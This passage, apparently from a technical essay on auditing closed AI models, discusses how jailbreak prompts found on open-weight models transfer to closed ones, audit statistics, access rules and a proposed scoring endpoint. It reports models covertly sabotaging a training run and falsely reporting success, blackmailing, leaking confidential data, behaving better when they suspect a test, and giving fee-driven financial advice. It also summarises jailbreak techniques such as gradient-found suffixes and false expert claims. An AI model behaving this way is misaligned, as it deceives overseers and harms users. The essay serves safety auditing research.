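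Companies also run different versions of the same system for different customers. Google offers "cyber-permissive" versions of Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon to organisations it has approved for defensive security work. A low rate of harmful answers from the public version may not hold for these. The same version can also behave differently across products, because each developer adds a system prompt that changes the probability of every answer. An auditor with the weights can include a system prompt in her calculations if she knows it, but the log-probabilities still won't reflect a filter that acts on the finished text.

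## Do prompts found on open-weight models work on closed ones?

An auditor who can't get log-probabilities from a closed model can search for prompts on an open-weight model instead, where she can score strings and compute gradients and activations. She then sends the prompts she finds to the closed model and reads its answers, which any customer can do. This strategy works to the extent that prompts transfer from the open-weight model to the closed one.

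An auditor can try prompts found on an open-weight model against a closed one, but still has to sample from the closed model to find out how it behaves. A string that is likely on Llama after a given prompt may be very unlikely on GPT-4o after the same one, and a propensity bound computed with Llama's log-probabilities holds only for Llama.

### The claims of 2023 and later tests

GCG, the gradient search for token sequences, made this strategy well known. In 2023 its inventors fitted a few sequences to Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open chat models, and added them to 388 harmful requests. GPT-3.5 complied with 86.6% of the requests, Google's PaLM-2 with 66% and GPT-4 with 46.9%, but Claude 2 with only 2.1%. These figures count a request as a success if any of four prompts worked. With the best single prompt, GPT-4 complied with 34.5% of requests, compared with 8% when nothing was added.

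The high figure for GPT-3.5 may be due in part to how Vicuna was trained. Its developers used conversations with ChatGPT, which made Vicuna partly a copy of GPT-3.5. GCG's inventors suggested this explanation and proposed making similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 to see whether attacks on those models would improve.

In the same experiments, transfer to closed models improved for about half of the 500 search steps and then began to decline, even though the loss on the open models didn't get worse. The later steps had probably fitted the prompt to details of Vicuna and Guanaco that the closed models didn't share. The prompt with the best string score on the substitute is therefore not always the best one to send to a closed model.

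In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) repeated the search and tested the results on 13 open models. They measured how much adding the GCG text raised the share of harmful answers. The average rise was zero for Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B, all of which were trained on comparisons of better and worse answers. Models trained to refuse only by imitating examples were easier to attack.

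Some prompts had little effect even on the models they were fitted to. Text that Meade and colleagues fitted to Llama-2-13B-Chat raised the rate of harmful answers on that model by only 4 percentage points. When they fitted three sequences to the 7B and 13B versions together, two had no effect on either model. In these cases the search failed to find an effective prompt, so the results don't show whether one would have transferred.

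Meade and colleagues don't think their results contradict the 2023 experiments. They also found that prompts transferred to GPT-3.5, though there was little transfer to GPT-4. But they give less weight to results from closed models, because outsiders don't know which filters surround those models and the companies could have since blocked the published attacks. GCG's inventors had warned the companies before publishing.

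### Prompts trained on Llama

Li and colleagues tried the same strategy with readable prompts. They took the investigator they had trained with Llama-3.1 8B's log-probabilities and sent its prompts to a larger Llama model and two closed models from 2024. The last column shows results for a second investigator, whose first training stage used synthetic chats instead of real ones.

| Model that received the prompts | Exact strings | Harmful requests | Harmful requests, synthetic chats |
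|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B (the training target) | 98.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 75.8% | 98% | 88% |
| GPT-4o, prompt as system message | 10.6% | 28% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, prompt as user message | 9.4% | 16% | 8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.9% | 26% | 0% |

For harmful requests, prompts transferred very well within the Llama family, even to a model almost nine times as large, but on the closed models at most 28% of the requests succeeded. Exact strings unsurprisingly did worse than requests on every model, since a single added word spoils an exact match.

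There were 50 harmful requests, so the 26% for Claude is 13 requests, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 16% to 40%. The differences between the success rates of 16%, 26% and 28% could be due to chance. The table also gives no success rates for the requests without an investigator's prompt, so it doesn't show how much the prompts contributed.

The results are for the best of 25 prompts per goal, but "best" is ambiguous. Llama's log-probabilities may have been used to choose a single prompt per goal to test on each closed model. Or all 25 may have been tested on each closed model, with a success on any of them counted, in which case a typical prompt transferred much less well than the table suggests.

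### Where the investigator learned its approach

The prompts for the investigator's first training stage came from WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with ChatGPT. Li and colleagues worried that some were human-written attacks, which the investigator could have learned to imitate. To check, they trained another investigator on UltraChat, a dataset generated by language models.

The paper emphasizes the result on Llama, where success stayed at 100%, so the investigator didn't need human-written attacks on that model. But the number of successful requests fell from 13 to none on Claude, and from 14 to none on GPT-4o with the prompt as a system message. Those drops are too large to be chance variation among 50 requests. With the prompt as a user message, GPT-4o's drop from eight to four could easily be chance.

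Other results also suggest that the investigator learned attacks from people. After the WildChat stage, before any training on harmful goals or log-probabilities, it already succeeded on 42% of the requests to Llama. The example prompt that Li and colleagues print from this stage addresses ChatGPT by name, although its target was Llama. Attacks in WildChat were written for OpenAI's models, so some of the apparent transfer to GPT-4o may come from old ChatGPT attacks that still work on a newer model. This can't fully explain the transfer to Claude unless the same attacks also work on other companies' models.

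But the two datasets differ in size and prompt length as well as in who wrote them. Li and colleagues used WildChat prompts of 128 to 1,024 characters. They took more than nine times as many prompts from UltraChat, all shorter than 100 tokens, or around 400 characters of English. One investigator was therefore trained on longer prompts than the other. If long prompts work better on closed models, for instance because they leave room for an elaborate scenario, length could explain part of the drop. Li and colleagues also trained only one investigator of each kind, and repeated training runs can differ a lot.

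A cleaner experiment would remove the human-written attacks from WildChat and retrain on the remaining prompts, keeping their number and length the same. A second test could send the removed attacks directly to GPT-4o and Claude. If they succeeded on a quarter of the requests without any investigator, the search on Llama would have added little for those models.

### Similar representations

A prompt can transfer between two models only if they react to it similarly. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested whether transfer depends on how similarly the models represent ordinary text. The study used 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and a fixed set of 10,329 prompts, which combined 313 harmful requests with 33 known ways of disguising them. Each model answered each prompt ten times, and a judge scored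 the answers from 0 to 1.

To compare two models, they gave both 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded each model's activations at the end of each prompt. For every prompt they listed the 100 others with the most similar activations. With $G$ for all the pairs of neighbours in one model and $G'$ for those in the other, the similarity of the models is

$$\frac{|G \cap G'|}{|G \cup G'|}$$

which is 1 if the lists are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. A similarity of 0.28 means that the models agree on about 44 of the 100 neighbours on average.

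Angell and colleagues then tested how well a prompt's average score on one model predicted its success on another. They calculated how often a random prompt that worked on the second model had scored higher on the first model than a random prompt that failed on the second. Guessing would be right half the time. Predictions were always good between very similar models, but ranged from poor to good between dissimilar ones. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, prediction quality was more closely related to similarity.

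This is a correlation, and similar models tend to share other things, such as a developer and training data. So Angell and colleagues made some models more similar on purpose, much as GCG's inventors had proposed. They trained a "student" model on a "teacher" model's answers to 52,000 harmless requests, mixed with the student's own refusals so that it would keep refusing. With Gemma-2 27B as the teacher and Qwen-2.5 14B as the student, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours to 59. Transfer from student to teacher improved in all three pairs they tried.

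One of the two tests used a fixed set of prompts and an unchanged teacher, so training the student didn't change the teacher's response to any prompt. The improvement came only from selection. The test counted prompts that scored highly on the student, and after training, those scores better predicted which prompts would work on the teacher. The other test used GCG to fit new prompts to the student, and these also worked better on the teacher than prompts fitted to the untrained student.

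Training on the teacher's answers can change a student in many ways, so the experiment doesn't prove that the measured similarity caused the transfer. Similarity and transfer didn't increase together during training. Angell and colleagues suggest this is because they measured similarity at only one layer.

Because harmless answers were enough, an auditor could collect 52,000 of them from a closed model and build a better substitute without seeing any log-probabilities. But all the teachers in the experiment were open-weight models with at most 27 billion parameters. The method might work less well for a much larger closed model, especially one whose reasoning is hidden.

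### Shared training data

Shared training data is one reason why models might represent text in similar ways, more than it is a rival explanation. The student became more like the teacher because it had trained on the teacher's answers. When Angell and colleagues tried the same training between two Llama models, similarity hardly changed. They point out that models in one family often already learn from the same data or from each other.

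The effect is clearest when models descend from the same pretrained model. *One Leak Away* (2025) used the internal representations of a pretrained Llama-2 model to predict which attack prompts would work on its fine-tuned descendants. The predictions were right about 75% of the time or more, even for a descendant not used to train the predictor. An auditor could use this method on a closed product fine-tuned from a known open-weight model, but not on Claude or GPT-6 Astra, whose pretrained versions are not public.

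Transluce's investigator, trained with the propensity bound on OpenAI's GPT-oss-20b, did as well on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so a shared developer can't account for all transfer.

### Plain language and fitted tokens

A plain-English request means much the same thing to any capable model, while a string of fragments may depend on quirks of the model it was fitted to. This explanation fits the fact that GCG's prompts transferred less well during the second half of its search. The explanation also fits the gap between GCG's 2.1% on Claude 2 and the 26% that Li and colleagues got on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the two studies used different prompts, requests and judges.

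Still, plain language isn't enough. The investigator that started from synthetic chats presumably wrote readable prompts too, and none of them worked on Claude. What a prompt asks for, or how it presents the request, must matter as well.

Images are the opposite case, because a search can adjust every pixel by a tiny amount and fit an image very closely to one model. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, studied more than 40 open models that accept both images and text. They looked for a single image that would make a model answer many harmful requests, by minimising

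$$-\sum_{n}\sum_{m} \log p_m(y_n \mid x_n, \text{image})$$

where $x_n$ is a request, $y_n$ a harmful answer to it, and $m$ runs over the attacked models. This is the exact-string objective again, with an image as the thing to be optimised.

The image always worked on the model it was fitted to and almost never on any other, even when the two models shared their image-processing part or their language model. An image fitted to eight models at once worked on all eight but on none outside the group. Adding more models to the search did not help the image work on other models, although it had seemed to help GCG.

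Schaeffer and colleagues then tested transfer between nearly identical models. They fitted an attack image to a model that had gone through its training data once, and the judge gave the model's answers a harmfulness score of about 87.5%. Two more passes through the same data removed most of the image's effect, lowering the score to about 40%, compared with 30% for no attack.

Schaeffer and colleagues got strong transfer only by fitting an image to eight close relatives of the target model, and even this failed when the target's training had an additional stage. An auditor of a closed model has no such set of relatives. Schaeffer and colleagues stress that they haven't shown transferable images to be impossible, and *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports finding some, using a looser objective that was less prone to overfit the substitute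 model.

Similar representations can't fully explain these results. Images didn't transfer even between models that shared a large component, while the text prompts in the fixed set often worked across model families. Transfer seems to depend as much on how closely a search fits its prompt to one model as on how similar the models are.

### Has transfer become weaker?

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are now old models. Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests the safeguards of AI models, discussed newer ones in a 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* His impression was that gibberish strings can still work, but that strings found with white-box access now transfer "a bit less well". He tentatively suggested that companies' training methods have become less alike, which makes it harder to find a good substitute for a closed model.

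Gleave has more experience with such attacks than most people, but he gave no figures. Another possible explanation is that closed models have better safeguards than they used to, which would also make transferred prompts fail more often.

FAR.AI's own tests show how much safeguards can matter. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it combined known jailbreak techniques into a large number of attacks and ran the same ones on four closed models. On Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, hundreds of attacks worked for more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as cybersecurity, but none did on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding an attack that worked on Grok in every area cost $58, while FAR.AI estimates that finding one for either Claude or GPT would cost more than $14,000, if one exists.

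FAR.AI didn't fit these attacks to an open-weight model, so the results can't show whether white-box transfer has declined, and a poor match between substitute and target can't explain the gap between the models. An auditor whose transferred prompts worked on Grok and failed on Fable 5 might conclude that her substitute resembles Grok more closely, when the difference comes from Fable 5's stronger defences.

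The companies could distinguish between the two explanations by running transferred prompts on their models with the external filters switched off and calculating the similarity measure that Angell and colleagues used, which requires activations. If similarity to open-weight models and transfer had fallen together from one generation to the next, Gleave's explanation would look much stronger.

His remark also applies more to fitted strings than to readable prompts. In the same interview, he says that many of the most effective techniques resemble social engineering, such as falsely claiming to be a licensed expert. Prompts like these don't depend on the details of one model's weights, so they could keep transferring even if fitted strings stopped doing so.

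### What a success or a failure shows

If a transferred prompt brings out the behaviour in the closed model, the auditor has direct evidence about that model, however she found the prompt. If Li and colleagues' investigator copied its approach from people's attacks on ChatGPT, that weakens the case for searching on Llama, but GPT-4o still gave the harmful answers.

The evidence applies only to the version the auditor tested, with its filters and settings. One confirmed answer shows that the behaviour is possible, but she needs repeated samples to estimate how often the prompt produces it. To show that the prompt caused the behaviour, she also has to send the request on its own, because GPT-4 sometimes complied without any attack in the GCG paper's tests.

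A failure is much weaker evidence, because the search never used the closed model's responses. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a probability $\pi$ that some findable prompt brings out the behaviour, and a probability $t$ that her transferred prompts would succeed if so. After they fail, the probability that such a prompt exists is

$$\frac{\pi(1-t)}{\pi(1-t) + (1-\pi)}$$

As an example with invented numbers, an auditor might believe there is an 80% chance that a closed model has a particular weakness ($\pi$), and that a prompt found on an open-weight model has a 20% chance of exposing that weakness if it exists ($t$). If the prompt fails, her estimate that the weakness exists falls only from 80% to 76%. If she had instead searched on the closed model itself, with a method that finds an existing weakness 95% of the time, a failure would lower her estimate to 17%.

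She usually doesn't know $t$. It varies from one pair of models to another, and she would have to know the closed model's weaknesses to measure it, which she is trying to find. Sending more prompts from the same investigator may not raise $t$ much, because they tend to share one approach and fail together.

Failed prompts can make a model look more resistant than it is. Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted the synthetic-chat investigator's prompts on all 50 requests, but the other investigator's prompts succeeded on 13 of them. Claude Sonnet 4 likewise looked far more resistant to Transluce's transferred prompts than to those of an investigator trained on that model's answers.

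A prompt's failure on the closed model is more informative if that model is known to be closely related to the open-weight substitute. For example, someone might fine-tune Llama-3.3 70B and sell access to it. If prompts that work on almost every request to the original all failed on the new version, the fine-tuning or a filter very probably contributed. Even then, the auditor would have shown only that the old prompts no longer work. To learn whether others do, she would need to run a new search on the product itself.

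## What can an outside auditor with only an API conclude?

An auditor who searches a closed product directly will want to report that the product can show a behaviour, that it does so at a certain rate on stated inputs, or that it never does. These claims need very different evidence.

| Claim | What samples and a judge support | What string scoring would add | What neither can show |
|---|---|---|---|
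| The behaviour can occur | One example, confirmed by a person, proves it | A faster search, and the probability of bad answers too rare to sample | How often real users would meet it |
| It occurs at a certain rate on stated inputs | An estimate with an error margin, unless the behaviour is very rare | Lower bounds and estimates for much rarer behaviour | The rate on other inputs |
| It does not occur | An upper limit on the rate for the inputs tested | The exact probability of one string after one prompt, but no useful upper limit for a described behaviour | That no other input brings it out |

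The leading closed models don't document string scoring, so for them the third column lists what an auditor has to do without.

### When one example is enough

Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in June and early July 2025. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exchange. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini through OpenAI's public developer API. Each company relaxed some external safety filters that would have interfered with the other's tests, which it doesn't do for ordinary customers. The results therefore describe the models and not ChatGPT, which can have further instructions and filters.

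A version of Claude Opus 4 that rarely refuses played the users and simulated their environment. Another copy of Opus 4 scored about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns, usually without being told which model had produced them. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often went along with clearly harmful requests when a system prompt encouraged them to. In one conversation, GPT-4.1 recommended risky funds to a 68-year-old widow who wanted a steady income, because the funds would earn her advisers higher fees.

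A transcript like that is enough to establish whether GPT-4.1 can give such advice, without log-probabilities. The scores are harder to interpret. Bowman and colleagues call their 250 starting scenarios a fairly arbitrary set and say that the absolute scores mean little, although clear differences between models usually reflected real differences in behaviour. Those differences also depended on the method. In these conversations o3 did as well as Anthropic's models or better, but when a second agent chose what to investigate, o3 did no better than the Claude 4 models.

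Anthropic had also built its tools for Claude. The tools passed tool calls as plain text instead of using OpenAI's dedicated format, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of all transcripts. Most often, the model claimed to use a tool but ended its turn without doing so. This error can look like good behaviour, for example when a model says it is sending a blackmail email but never sends it. The auditors couldn't include o3-pro, because it didn't work with the API their tools supported, and they couldn't run tests that needed a model's private reasoning.

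In a separate set of hand-built scenarios, o3 used blackmail in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%. The auditors had to modify the scenarios for these two models, so their rates aren't comparable with the other models' rates. Bowman and colleagues recommend treating such results as proof that the behaviour exists rather than as a measure of how misaligned each model is.

### What a rate describes

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, estimated how often such behaviour recurs. They wrote simulated workplaces, explored them with Petri, and picked out striking transcripts by hand. They then ran each chosen scenario 20 times per model and had GPT-5.5 classify the outcomes.

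In one scenario, the target is a research agent at an AI company and objects to an experiment on another model. Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced a file so that the training run would make no real change, then reported that the training had succeeded. It admitted this only when a simulated colleague asked direct questions. It covertly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 did so once, and the other ten models never did.

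Gemini covertly sabotaged its task in 11 of 20 runs, which gives a 95% interval of about 34% to 74%. For a model with no covert sabotage in 20 runs, the interval still extends to 16%. Lynch and colleagues say that 20 runs can show that a behaviour recurs but can't rank the models. The rates also depend on the exact scenario as much as on the model. Lynch and colleagues developed this one mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so a different version might have brought out more sabotage from the others. In another scenario, about leaking safety results, Opus 4.5 never sent confidential information out itself in 20 runs, but it had done so more often in earlier versions with a more active human go-between.

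The intervals also don't account for the judge's mistakes, and Lynch and colleagues found systematic mistakes that more samples can't average out. They gave judges 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether it had complied. When the prompt said that developers would use the label "non-compliant" to train such refusals away, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls. When the prompt said that the label "compliant" would have this effect, it gave the wrong label in 16.7%.

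GPT-5.5 gave the wrong label in 11.1% of calls under the first prompt. This doesn't show that it is a more neutral judge in general, because the transcripts concerned AI welfare and surveillance, on which Claude models seem to have strong views. A stricter definition of compliance reduced Mythos Preview's errors to 6.7%, partly because the model often declined to give a label. An auditor should avoid telling a judge how its verdict will affect the target, and should test the judge on transcripts she has already labelled herself.

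### Measuring changes instead of rates

An auditor who adjusts a scenario until the target misbehaves can misread the result. Suppose she finds sabotage in a scenario where the company plans to shut the target down. The sabotage may be self-preservation, or she may have found wording that would make the target do almost anything. If she then removes the threat and sabotage becomes rarer, that may only be because she tuned the rest of the scenario with the threat in place.

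*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, dealt with this problem by randomly varying 12 features of 11 scenarios. Six were "strategic" features, such as a threat to replace the model or a conflict between its goal and the company's, which should matter to a model pursuing its own ends. The other six included the date and the amount of irrelevant text. When the researchers adjusted a scenario to produce more misbehaviour, they tested the change on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models. They collected 628,653 samples from 23 models and used judge models to decide whether each sample contained the unwanted action.

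They then fitted a logistic regression,

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + c_1(F_1) + \dots + c_{12}(F_{12})$$

where $p$ is the probability of the unwanted action, $b$ is a starting level for each model and scenario, and each $c_i$ is the shift caused by feature $F_i$. Because the left side is the logarithm of the odds, a feature that doubles the odds takes a rate from 1% to about 2%, or from 33% to 50%. The method is Bayesian, so it starts with a vague assumption about each shift and gives a range of plausible values after seeing the data.

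To compare the two groups of features, they measured how much the regression's fit improved over a version with no features. With $A$ for the improvement from the strategic features alone, $B$ for the others alone and $C$ for all 12, the strategic share is

$$\frac{A - B + C}{2C}$$

If $A$ were 40, $B$ 50 and $C$ 100 (invented numbers), the share would be 45%. Most models had shares between 30% and 70%. Stated goals and goal conflicts had the most consistent influence, raising the rate of unwanted actions in 92% of the cases with a clear effect. Whether the action would achieve anything mattered little, which is some evidence that the models weren't carefully pursuing outcomes. However, the scenarios often conveyed the action's likely effectiveness subtly, and the models may have missed it.

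This method needs only sampled text, but it works poorly when the behaviour is rare. Järviniemi and colleagues saw no unwanted actions in many combinations of model and scenario, and left six models out of one comparison because the data were inconclusive. If no sample contains the behaviour, the regression can't identify which features matter. String scoring could help, because the log-probability of a harmful action would change with each feature even if the action never appeared in the samples. Jaipersaud and Creager used a roughly similar score on an open-weight model, comparing the logits of two answer letters. If the target reasons before acting, the auditor would also need to score its reasoning or average over it.

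Järviniemi and colleagues doubt that their findings carry over directly to ordinary use. They had tuned the scenarios to produce misbehaviour, some models' outputs described the situation as a test, and many of the unwanted actions were fairly mild. Calling the behaviour truly strategic would also require knowing what the models believed about their situation, which the researchers couldn't establish.

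### When nothing turns up

In 10 of the 11 scenarios, GPT-5 took no unwanted action in any of 5,309 samples. In the other scenario, it failed to flag an incorrect automated decision in 678 of 2,248 samples, or 30%. Järviniemi and colleagues caution that models sometimes failed there because they were confused about the task. Still, an auditor who had built only the other 10 scenarios would have found no unwanted actions.

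Even within one scenario, finding no leaks puts an upper limit only on the average leak rate. GPT-5.2 leaked nothing in 2,172 samples of a scenario about confidential information, which gives a limit of about 0.14% by the 3/n rule. But the scenario's 12 features can combine in about 7.4 million ways, and the samples covered at most 2,172 of them. If one combination in a thousand made the model leak every time, an audit of this size would still have about an 11% chance of sampling none of those combinations.

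A target may also behave well because it suspects a test. Lynch and colleagues report that when researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being evaluated, its blackmail rate in an older scenario rose from 0% to about 7%. More samples from the unmodified model would probably still have shown a rate near zero, and string scoring would have measured the same cautious model. The intervention could have changed more than the model's suspicion, so 7% isn't necessarily the rate in real use. Suspicion doesn't always suppress bad behaviour. Gemini covertly sabotaged the experiment in seven of the 12 runs where it wrote that it might be in a test, and in four of the other eight.

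Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat an audit as a hypothesis test, which starts from a presumption and rejects it only if the evidence is strong enough. This makes it possible to say exactly what a clean result establishes. Suppose a rule allows at most 1% of answers to a stated set of prompts to be harmful, and an auditor samples 300 answers at random.

- If she presumes that the company complies, she needs at least seven harmful answers to reject this at the usual 5% level.
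- If she presumes that it doesn't comply, she needs 300 clean answers to reject that.
- With one to six harmful answers, neither presumption falls, and the verdict depends on which one the law chose.

The presumption also affects how much data the company will share. The company gains by sharing as little as possible if the auditor has to prove a violation, but has a reason to share more if it has to prove its own compliance. New York City's law on automated hiring tools calls for "statistically significant" audits without stating a presumption. Cen and Alur point out that no test can confirm, with statistical significance, the presumption it started from.

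Some rules concern the worst case instead of the average. Cen and Alur write such a rule as

$$\max_{x \in S} \ell(f(x), x) \le \eta$$

where $f$ is the model, $S$ the set of permitted inputs, $\ell$ the harm done by an answer and $\eta$ the most harm allowed. Samples can reveal a violation. To show that there is none, an auditor would have to try every input or assume something about the ones she skipped, and a language model accepts far too many inputs to try them all.

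### Budgets, accounts and models that change

An auditor needs about 3,000 clean answers in total to put an upper limit of 0.1% on the average rate over 1,000 prompts. To put the same limit on each prompt's rate separately, she needs 3,000 clean answers per prompt, or three million in total. At Google's price for Gemini 4 Argon, with the 520 output tokens per answer assumed earlier, three million answers would cost about $31,000. For 95% confidence that all 1,000 limits hold at once, she needs about 9,900 clean answers per prompt, which would cost over $100,000 in total. Cen and Alur warn about this problem of repeated testing, which gets worse if the auditor keeps adding tests in response to earlier results.

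Budgets also limit which models people study. Järviniemi and colleagues dropped GPT-5 pro, o1-pro and o3-pro because they cost much more per token than the others. Limits on answer length can also hide behaviour. In their test of judges, Lynch and colleagues raised Opus 4.8's limit from 10,000 to 32,000 tokens. Its rate of wrong labels rose from 50.0% to 74.4%, because the shorter limit had cut off some answers before the label.

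An outside auditor also depends on an account that the provider controls. The provider may suspend it if she sends thousands of harmful requests, so she may need permission for the most important tests. But once the provider knows who she is, it could treat her requests differently. Casper and colleagues also note that developers who know the tests can train a model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. To guard against these problems, an auditor can keep some prompts secret and repeat part of the study from an ordinary account, within the provider's rules.

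Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 clean answers, but the provider replaces the model halfway through. She can put an upper bound of 0.3% on the average rate of bad answers across the two versions, but the bound for the current version is 0.6%, because only 500 answers came from it. She should record dates and version names, and repeat a fixed set of prompts throughout. With string scoring, she could detect most changes in a few queries, since the same text should get nearly the same score while the model and its settings are unchanged.

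### The dispute over access

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that audits through an API aren't rigorous enough. An auditor who sees only inputs and outputs can't study a filter separately from the model behind it, trace a failure to its cause, or fine-tune the model to bring out abilities that training has hidden. They also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about training data, methods, deployment and the company's own tests. They worry that weak audits can create false confidence and become the accepted standard.

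Cen and Alur ask which kind of access an auditor can't do without: training data, the training procedure, the model's architecture, or the trained model itself. The same data, procedure or architecture can produce models that behave very differently, so only the trained model gives direct evidence about the system people will use. They conclude that every auditor should at least be able to query it. They also like that query access exposes few trade secrets, works before release, and lets auditors apply the same test to different systems.

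The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur say that queries aren't always sufficient and name log-probabilities as a possible supplement. Casper and colleagues also treat sampling probabilities as a step up from plain queries, because they allow additional attacks. Both papers state that an auditor can't draw general conclusions from a finite number of queries without further assumptions. They disagree about when auditors should get more than query access. Casper and colleagues would give auditors deep access whenever the public needs a high level of scrutiny, while Cen and Alur would add access only when a particular test requires it.

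Later evidence supports parts of both arguments. Casper and colleagues would predict the blackmail result for Sonnet 4.5, since uncovering the higher rate required access to the model's internals. They would also predict Burzyński and colleagues' success on very hard tasks, which depended on weakening the target and then restoring it. However, the best tools in AuditBench didn't read activations, and Transluce's investigators did far better against Claude Sonnet 4 when trained on its own answers than when trained with another model's log-probabilities. That fits Cen and Alur's view that an auditor should above all test the system being audited.

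A black-box audit can misrepresent how a system behaves in practice if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Cen and Alur therefore go too far when they say that the results are guaranteed to be faithful. They contrast AI systems with human recruiters, who could hide their true preferences from an auditor, but such a model raises the same difficulty. Auditors also can't simply apply one test to every system, as the tool errors in Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models show.

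Casper and colleagues' case for deeper access is weaker when an auditor wants to show that a behaviour does not occur. Such access gives her more ways to find a problem, but it doesn't yet let her rule one out. They suggest, for example, that she could check for sycophancy by testing whether a classifier can tell from a model's activations if a user is liberal or conservative. If no classifier could, the model probably wouldn't tailor its answers to the user's politics. However, a capable model will nearly always represent what the user has just said, so it would rarely pass this check. A classifier can also fail because it is badly trained. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to scale a thorough analysis of a model's workings, and on AuditBench's most reticent models the white-box tools did worse than conversation alone.

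### What laws and pledges provide

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act. It can request access through an API or by other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluations. The article doesn't mention logits or string scoring, though its wording is broad enough to cover them. It gives no rights to auditors the Commission hasn't appointed.

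The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate access" for external evaluators but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, doesn't specify what that means in practice. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to hosting embedded third-party evaluators, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. An embedded evaluator could use the company's own tools to score strings if the company allowed it. A commitment to host evaluators doesn't guarantee that permission, so their contracts should explicitly include string scoring.

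### A scoring endpoint for vetted auditors

Transluce proposes a narrower form of access, an endpoint that lets vetted auditors score strings. An auditor would send a prompt and a text, and the endpoint would return the log-probability of the text. The auditor could then run Li and colleagues' search for exact strings or compute a propensity bound on the closed model itself, without seeing its weights or activations.

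An auditor who gets only a total log-probability for each string can still recover the log-probability of any token. She scores a text with the token at the end, scores it again without the token, and subtracts. With enough of these numbers she could reconstruct the model's last layer, as researchers did with OpenAI's older models. Logits are products of weights and activations, and Casper and colleagues say that sharing such products may let someone work out the weights, while sharing a small part of the weights themselves may be fairly safe.

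The provider therefore has to limit how many scores each auditor gets and watch for groups of auditors who pool them. The limit can still allow a study as large as Li and colleagues' web-text experiment. The provider could also round each score to the nearest 0.1, which would make it harder to reconstruct the model's last layer. Rounding would change a string's apparent probability by at most about 5%, which hardly matters when its probabilities under different prompts differ by a factor of ten or more.

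Vetting would keep the scores away from most attackers, but a vetted auditor could still leak them. Casper and colleagues point to financial auditing, where contracts, confidentiality rules and penalties limit leaks. They also suggest a process for resolving a developer's objections to an auditor's request. For more sensitive tests, an auditor could write code against a mock version of the model and have the company run it on the real one, or she could work on the company's premises, as nuclear inspectors do.

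For a reasoning model, the endpoint would have to accept the reasoning as well as the answer. This would increase the security risk, because scores for chains of reasoning could help a competitor train a copy of the model. A company might reasonably allow fewer of these scores, or require the auditor to compute them on the company's premises.

The auditor would also need to know that the endpoint uses the same model as the public API. She can check this with short answers that the model gives often enough to show up in samples. If the endpoint gives an answer a probability of 30%, it should appear about 300 times in 1,000 samples from the public API at the same settings, give or take 28. A clear mismatch on several prompts would suggest a different model, a hidden system prompt, or a filter that changes some answers.
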